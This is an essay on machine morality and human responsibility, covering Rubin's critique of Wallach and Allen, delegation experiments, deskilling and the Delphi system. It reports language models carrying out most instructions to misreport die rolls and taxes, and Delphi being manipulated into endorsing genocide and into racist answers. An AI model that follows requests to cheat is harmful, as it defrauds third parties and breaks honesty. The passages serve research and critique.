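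*R.U.R.* is a poorer guide to what idleness does to people, because its characters offer several opinions about why childbirth has ended and the play never explains it. Rubin quotes a long speech in which Alquist blames a life without work or suffering. But just before that speech, in Wyllie's translation, Alquist answers Helena's question with "You think I know?", and Gall later tells her that nobody understands the cause.

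Rubin quotes Alquist as objecting to Domin's paradise because there was "some kind of virtue in work and fatigue", but Wyllie's translation has "some sort of dignity". The difference matters because Rubin's argument is about character, and work might give a person dignity without making him any better. The robots spare Alquist because he works with his hands as they do.

### Delegation and the comparison with slavery

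People have always handed decisions to others, often for good reasons. A head teacher who lets a deputy plan the timetable has more time for a child in trouble. The first two premises therefore lead to irresponsibility only if people hand over the decisions that matter most, or find nothing better to do with the time they save. Rubin has some reason to expect trouble, since the machines he discusses are meant for "the most challenging and difficult areas of human affairs". Supervision is also a difficulty. The head teacher can remain answerable for the timetable because she knows enough to spot a bad one, but somebody who had left moral decisions to a machine for years might lose the ability to tell when it was wrong.

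The comparison with slavery is only partly helpful. Owning slaves can make people cruel, because they get used to ignoring another person's will, and helpless, because they forget how to do things for themselves. But cruelty needs a victim, or something that seems like one. To prove to Helena that his typist Sulla is a robot, Domin orders another robot to take her away and have her cut open. A man who gave such orders every day about something so like a woman might well become callous, whereas using a program that approves loans gives people no practice in cruelty.

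People can become helpless by relying on anything that does their work for them, whether or not it is a person. For machines without feelings, Rubin could drop the word "slave" and say that people lose abilities they don't use. The comparison to slavery would hold much better for the truly sentient machines he has in mind, but then the main victims would be the machines.

### Experiments on delegation and dishonesty

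*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) lists driving, investing, hiring and firing, and engaging military targets among the decisions people already leave to machines. The researchers ran 13 experiments, grouped into four main studies, to test whether delegation increases cheating.

In the first study, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so they could make more money by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in different ways.

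| Who reported the rolls | What participants did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participants | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Said what it should report for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Chose honest, partly inflated or always-six examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

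In a second study, with 801 people, one group again reported for themselves, but everyone else could choose whether to delegate. About half of those given the choice delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as those in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without spelling it out. Part of the fall in honesty may come from how they measured it, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and a person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues changed the labels on the dial, and when they analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into types. To their surprise, honesty also fell among participants who had to write out every false report in advance.

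This is good evidence for part of the responsibility argument. People behaved worse when they delegated, and worst when they left the machine to work out the details, which is close to what Rubin meant by a machine that decides. It is weaker evidence that machines are worse than human go-betweens. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than humans. In the fourth study, people reported earnings that were taxed at 35 per cent, with the tax going to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the money, slightly less than the 85.0 per cent they wanted human agents to declare.

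Delegation to other people can have similar effects. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose someone else to share out money for them and tended to pick whoever would give the least away. The 2022 paper found, however, that delegation to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a likely loss. So the effect of delegation seems to depend a good deal on the task and on how people give their instructions.

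The agents differed much more. Köbis and colleagues found that human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. Language models carried out about 95 per cent of them in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and newer models have since replaced them. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on most of the tested models in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting worked best, as long as it came at the end of the user's message.

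These models behaved like the company's uncomplaining servants in *R.U.R.*, and a machine with functional morality ought to have refused, so the experiments give some reason to build moral machines. Rubin could reply that only the machine would be showing restraint, and the person who asked it to cheat would be no more honest than before. That seems right, but the Red Cross would still get its money if the machine refused.

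One result counts against the second premise. After doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. But they had little to gain from delegating a few reports worth a few cents, and Rubin was thinking of machines that make hard decisions well.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

A study of colonoscopies offers some evidence on this. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes work by Budzyń and colleagues on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. The study covered only procedures done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. They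 may have come to rely on the software, but they were not randomly assigned to use it, and differences in patients or season might account for some of the fall.

Beginners may fare differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with such software did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so the finding is tentative. Both results could be true, since a beginner learns from having growths pointed out and an expert may stop looking so hard.

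Finding growths during a colonoscopy is a professional skill that can be checked against a right answer, while moral judgement often has no agreed answer. A single session of ten die rolls, with at most 60 cents at stake, can't show whether years of leaving decisions to machines would make a person less honest or less willing to answer for what she does. To find that out, researchers would have to study how people decide when the machine is absent, as Budzyń and colleagues did for colonoscopies, but over years rather than a few months.

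## Wallach and Allen's Moral Machines and its authors' answers

Rubin's argument about responsibility concerns machines that decide hard questions well. *Moral Machines* deals mostly with simpler machines, and Wallach and Allen thought even these would need a mixture of top-down and bottom-up design.

A top-down designer has to choose a moral theory, and philosophers can't tell her which. In a 2022 podcast, Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, Allen explained that philosophers like to test theories against unusual cases and mostly reject relativism. This leaves them with several competing theories and no agreed way to pick one. The theories are also very abstract, as Allen discovered when he wrote "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" (2000) with Jason Zinser and the ethicist Gary Varner. Allen had brought Varner in because he felt he didn't know enough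 about ethics, but they soon saw that ethical theory doesn't give engineers the specific advice they need.

A bottom-up designer avoids that choice, but the machine may learn the wrong thing and then have no principles to check its habits against. Wallach and Allen therefore favoured a hybrid, in which learning supplies fast responses and a top-down part reflects on them. In the last third of the book, they discuss hybrids and consider what else such a machine might need, such as emotions, a body or the ability to work out what people believe.

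Rubin wrote in The New Atlantis that Wallach and Allen, "broadly speaking", let the AI model human moral development. He thought this attracted them because how people become moral is at least an empirical question, and theories about it look easier to program than utilitarianism or Kant. His description is about half right, because the book does stress emotion and the imitation of human cognitive architecture, as the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also noticed, but Rubin leaves out the top-down half. This omission matters to his argument that a machine will inherit its teachers' confusions. A child who grows up among people who cheat foreigners may learn to do the same, but if she has also learned that everyone deserves fair treatment, she can use that principle to criticise the habit. A hybrid machine might do something similar. Rubin's demand for moral content still applies,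 since somebody would have to choose the principles, though choosing a few principles is much less work than specifying every right answer.

Rubin also notes that Wallach and Allen worried about legal liability for a machine that reasons about morals only as well as an average person. A machine that did better than average might still raise this worry. In a discussion of his 2011 column, Allen cited an example from Google's Peter Norvig, who imagined that robots drove half the cars in the United States and that road deaths fell from about 42,000 a year to 31,000. Norvig asked whether the manufacturers would get a reward or ten thousand lawsuits. Allen thought Norvig expected the lawsuits.

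### Does a moral machine need principles?

The column, "The Future of Moral Machines", appeared in The New York Times on 25 December 2011, according to Allen's list of publications. The National Humanities Center co-published it on its forum, where the philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected to how Allen had framed the problem. Dancy is a leading defender of moral particularism, the view that general principles cannot settle what is right because a feature that counts in favour of one act may not count in favour of another.

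Dancy argued that a machine needs to pick the appropriate response to a situation, and that it does not matter whether it follows moral principles in doing so. He said that negligence, for example, has no general criteria, yet people who understand the concept can tell case by case whether somebody was negligent, and the law sensibly leaves the question to juries. He thought a machine might learn from past cases much as children do, and might then pass its skill directly to another machine, whereas each person has to learn for herself.

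Allen agreed with much of this. He suggested that ethical theories might be mainly useful for identifying features, such as overall welfare, by which people can evaluate actions afterwards. He regarded "maximise welfare" as a rule of thumb, and did not think any higher principle could settle conflicts between such rules. But he wanted to find out how much a more rule-bound system could achieve, and compared the problem to the board game Go. The best Go programs of 2011 played like advanced amateurs, and nobody knew whether existing methods could match the subtle judgement of the best human players.

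In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the master player Lee Sedol at Go. As Allen explained on the Carnegie Council podcast, its programmers supplied the rules of the game, and the program learned which moves were likely to lead to a win. This is encouraging for Dancy's view, because the program's judgement went well beyond any rules its programmers could have written down. But AlphaGo could learn from who won each game, and moral decisions often have no such definite result to learn from.

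The exchange also gives Wallach and Allen a better defence than Rubin allowed for. Rubin suspects that people who won't say which acts are right have given in to relativism. But a jury that can't define negligence is not relativist about it, and a designer might decline to write a moral code because she thinks no code would be accurate. The drawback is that people could then check the machine only by judging its decisions one at a time, so they would have to remain good at judging.

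### Autonomy and the ability to do wrong

Rubin's most specific objection to Wallach and Allen concerns autonomy. Children develop morally partly by learning what not to do. A machine modelled on them would have to be autonomous yet unable to make those wrong choices, and Rubin says it can't be both. Since the machines are supposed to make split-second decisions, he asks why anyone should assume that they would lose their autonomy. He seems to expect them to remain autonomous and the safeguard to fail.

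Whether there is a contradiction depends on what "autonomous" means. For Kant, autonomy was the freedom of a self-aware being to act on its own reasons, and a being with that freedom can presumably choose badly. Allen said on the Carnegie Council podcast that several philosophers had objected to the word for this reason. He and Wallach had agreed that machines lacked Kant's kind of autonomy. They used the word to mean that machines act without a person checking every decision, and Allen compared them to a small child whom nobody is watching. In this sense, a machine can be autonomous and still be unable to do some wrong things. A cash machine, for example, works without supervision but can't pay out more than its owners' limit.

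So functional morality escapes the dilemma logically. But in practice, designers can block only the wrong acts they have thought of, and functional morality is meant for situations they have not foreseen. Wallach made the related point on the podcast that when a person and an automated system fail together, engineers often blame the person and propose giving the machine more autonomy, which makes it harder for people to predict what it will do.

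Rubin was therefore right to expect mistakes, but Wallach and Allen had not promised a machine that couldn't make any. In a passage of the book that Allen posted under his column, they write that systems that use moral criteria to rank courses of action are preferable to systems that ignore moral issues. Rubin doesn't compare the two. To reject functional morality as unsafe, he would need to show that it makes an unsupervised machine more dangerous. It could do so if, for instance, people supervised the machine less because they thought it had good morals.

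### The charge of wanting a post-human future

Rubin describes writers on machine morality as focused on "the glories of an AI-powered, post-human future". This describes the transhumanist Yudkowsky of 2001 reasonably well, but Wallach and Allen poorly. Their book says that autonomous machines "aren't going to attempt a global takeover any time soon" and turns to the harm that machines were already causing. Allen doubted the Singularity and said that machines able to follow moral principles were as far in the future as the coining of the word "robot" was in the past. According to Wallach, other critics had made the opposite complaint, that the book showed a failure of imagination because it said so little about machines as clever as people.

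Wallach was also worried about what technology might do to human nature. On their blog, Wallach and Allen (2012) listed Wallach's article "From Robots to Techno Sapiens". Its summary includes two questions close to Rubin's own concerns, whether something essential about being human is sacred and must be preserved, and which tasks people should turn over to robots at all.

Rubin's claim that the researchers share the materialism of Čapek's inventors is better supported, at least in Allen's case. Allen thinks people should in principle be able to build a machine with full moral agency, while Wallach doubts that computers can have some of the higher capacities this would require. They wrote the book by consensus and mostly left this disagreement out, and Allen says readers have told him they wish the two had argued it through. Rubin criticised them as if they held a single view, but little in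 the book suggested otherwise.

### Who remains responsible?

Wallach, Allen and Yudkowsky appear not to have published a reply that names Rubin. Judging by title, the closest to a reply is Allen and Wallach's chapter "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms, or Abdication of Human Responsibility?", in the collection *Robot Ethics* (2011). Its title recalls both Rubin's objection about autonomy ("Contradiction in Terms") and his argument about responsibility ("Abdication of Human Responsibility"). On the Carnegie Council podcast, Allen recalled that the chapter addressed about half a dozen criticisms he and Wallach had heard since *Moral Machines* came out, and that they thought the book had already dealt with all but one.

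The exception came from the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who asked why Wallach and Allen concentrated on autonomy when people often set a machine's agenda and decide what part it will play. She wanted more attention to the whole arrangement of people and machines involved in a decision. Wallach says her criticism helped turn him toward studying how people and machines can work together. Allen also took it seriously, though he doesn't go as far as Johnson. Her point is useful to Rubin because it shifts attention from the machine's morals to the people who decide what to use it for.

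Wallach and Allen had discussed one part of Rubin's worry about responsibility in their book. In the passage Allen posted, they warn that calling a machine a moral agent might tempt people to "pass the buck" when something goes wrong. They predicted that companies might promote an independent legal status for intelligent machines, like that of corporations, to limit their own obligations. They also expected blame to be hard to assign in complex systems. For example, investigators needed a great deal of time and money to trace the 1986 Challenger disaster to small O-rings.

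Wallach and Allen answered that an agent's responsibility does not cancel the responsibility of whoever employs it. A man who hires a contract killer can't excuse himself by saying the killer should have applied his own ethical standards. This is convincing about blame, but Rubin is mainly worried about how people will behave and what they will become. The man may well have hired a killer because he could not have fired the gun himself. In the die-roll experiments on delegation, many more participants cheated when they told a machine what to do than when they reported the rolls themselves, though they were just as answerable in both cases.

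Wallach went further in the article listed on the blog. He wrote that those who "design, market and deploy systems" should not escape responsibility for what the systems do, and that people must reject technologies that take away an individual's freedom of will. The rule about designers would help stop companies from blaming their machines, but it leaves out the influence of owners. A commenter on Allen's column pointed out that two copies of the same learning machine may behave quite differently after a few weeks with different owners, so how people treat a machine may matter more than who built it.

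Even without that gap, the rule would not resolve Rubin's objection, because a world in which a few engineers are responsible for the moral decisions of millions of users would look rather like the one he accused Domin of planning in *R.U.R.* Wallach's second principle comes closer to Rubin's concern, but people who gladly hand over their decisions have stopped using their freedom of will, and it isn't obvious that they have lost it.

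The blog post *Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes* (2012) quotes the paragraph of Allen's column in which he asks whether talk of artificial moral agents contributes to "our own dehumanization" and to the reduction of human autonomy. He replies that people have oversold such pessimism for centuries, and that a ban would not keep increasingly autonomous robots out of homes and the care of the elderly. He thinks it is more sensible to work out what to do with machines that are "somewhat autonomous" and partly sensitive to ethics. He says people want machines to do chores without constant monitoring, and that software that handles credit card purchases and stock control frees people for other things.

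This is a good reply to someone who wants to prohibit the research, which Rubin does not propose, but a weaker reply to his question about what people will have left to do. Allen describes the other things as ones "that we don't yet know how to construct machines to do", which concedes that machines may eventually do them too. If his and Wallach's field succeeds, machines will take over more of what people do, including moral judgement. His examples are also chores. Nobody becomes a worse person by not counting tins in a warehouse, but someone who never has to decide how to care for an ageing parent might.

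A later debate raised similar questions but did not respond to Rubin. In 2019 Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins challenged the reasons machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents, and a group of machine ethicists answered them. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan weighed both sides and concluded that there are strong reasons to continue building such agents, provided people do so responsibly. They wrote that it seems inevitable that robots in rich social settings will need moral skills. That may be true of a robot that looks after children, but people must first choose to give a robot that job, and Rubin asked why they would.

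### Delphi and human wisdom

In 2022 Wallach said that nobody had seriously tried to build a machine that makes moral judgements until the recent program Delphi. He credited it to OpenAI, but it was built by the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which is named after Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. Delphi was a language model that had learned from people's moral judgements. A user typed in a situation, and Delphi returned one of 20 or 30 short verdicts, such as that the act was wrong or acceptable.

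Allen and his colleague Brett Karlan published a critique of Delphi, an online system that gave moral judgements on situations typed in by ordinary users. Its answers condemned someone for mashing potatoes "violently" to feed her children, and accepted genocide if the user added that it would save a certain number of people. Other users easily got racist and sexist answers. Within weeks its builders had added disclaimers that it was a research experiment and not a moral adviser. Allen asked Delphi about putting such a system on the internet, and soon got the answer that this was unacceptable.

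On the Carnegie Council podcast, Allen blamed Delphi's design. Its builders had rejected the top-down approach because philosophers had worked on it for centuries without success, and concluded that only a bottom-up approach could work. They never considered a hybrid, which Allen had been recommending for more than 20 years. Wallach asked some of the better-known people in machine ethics whether the builders had consulted them, and none had heard from the builders. Delphi's verdict on mashed potatoes supports Allen's diagnosis, since even a crude check on whether anyone was hurt would have caught the error. Delphi did worse than the ordinary human confusion Rubin had predicted, because people do not disagree about such a case.

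Some of what Allen said about AI on the podcast is now out of date. He said GPT-3 would ramble and contradict itself without noticing, so a human editor had to pick out the good parts. Current models can revise their own drafts. Anthropic's method of training Claude with a written constitution is also much closer to a hybrid than Delphi's was.

Allen's remarks about people have held up better. He described a Google drawing game in which a neural network tried to guess what each player had drawn. The program did not learn during play, but a friend told him it was amazing because it got better as she used it. After each round, it showed her drawings it had recognised, and she had begun to draw like that without noticing. Allen thinks people adapt to machines in this way all the time, and that it is not always good for them. This is a small example of what Rubin meant by becoming subject to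 a machine. Someone who often asked a machine for moral advice might similarly start to describe her problems in whatever terms got a clear answer.

Allen also worried that people would defer to an advisory system that had usually been right, assuming it would go on being right even if they had no way to understand its advice. He and Wallach had already asked, in *Wise machines* (2011), whether reliance on computers might harm students' education. By 2022 Allen and Karlan were working on what they called machine wisdom, by which they meant mainly the wisdom of the people who design and use machines. They defined wisdom as understanding the limits of one's own knowledge. Allen pointed out that pilots must train for the moments when complex equipment fails, while owners of self-driving cars need not, and he doubted that either the manufacturers or the owners wanted such training.

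He proposed to "throw a curveball from time to time" by regularly putting people in situations where they find they do not understand what the system is doing. He thought this might do more good than having the machine explain itself after a failure. It is the most useful answer either author has given to the responsibility argument, because it tries to keep people alert while they keep using the machine. Such tests would be easiest to arrange for driving, where a simulator can stage a crash and everyone agrees that the car should have stopped. For moral decisions, the tester would need to know when the machine's advice was bad, and the person being tested would need enough practice to notice.
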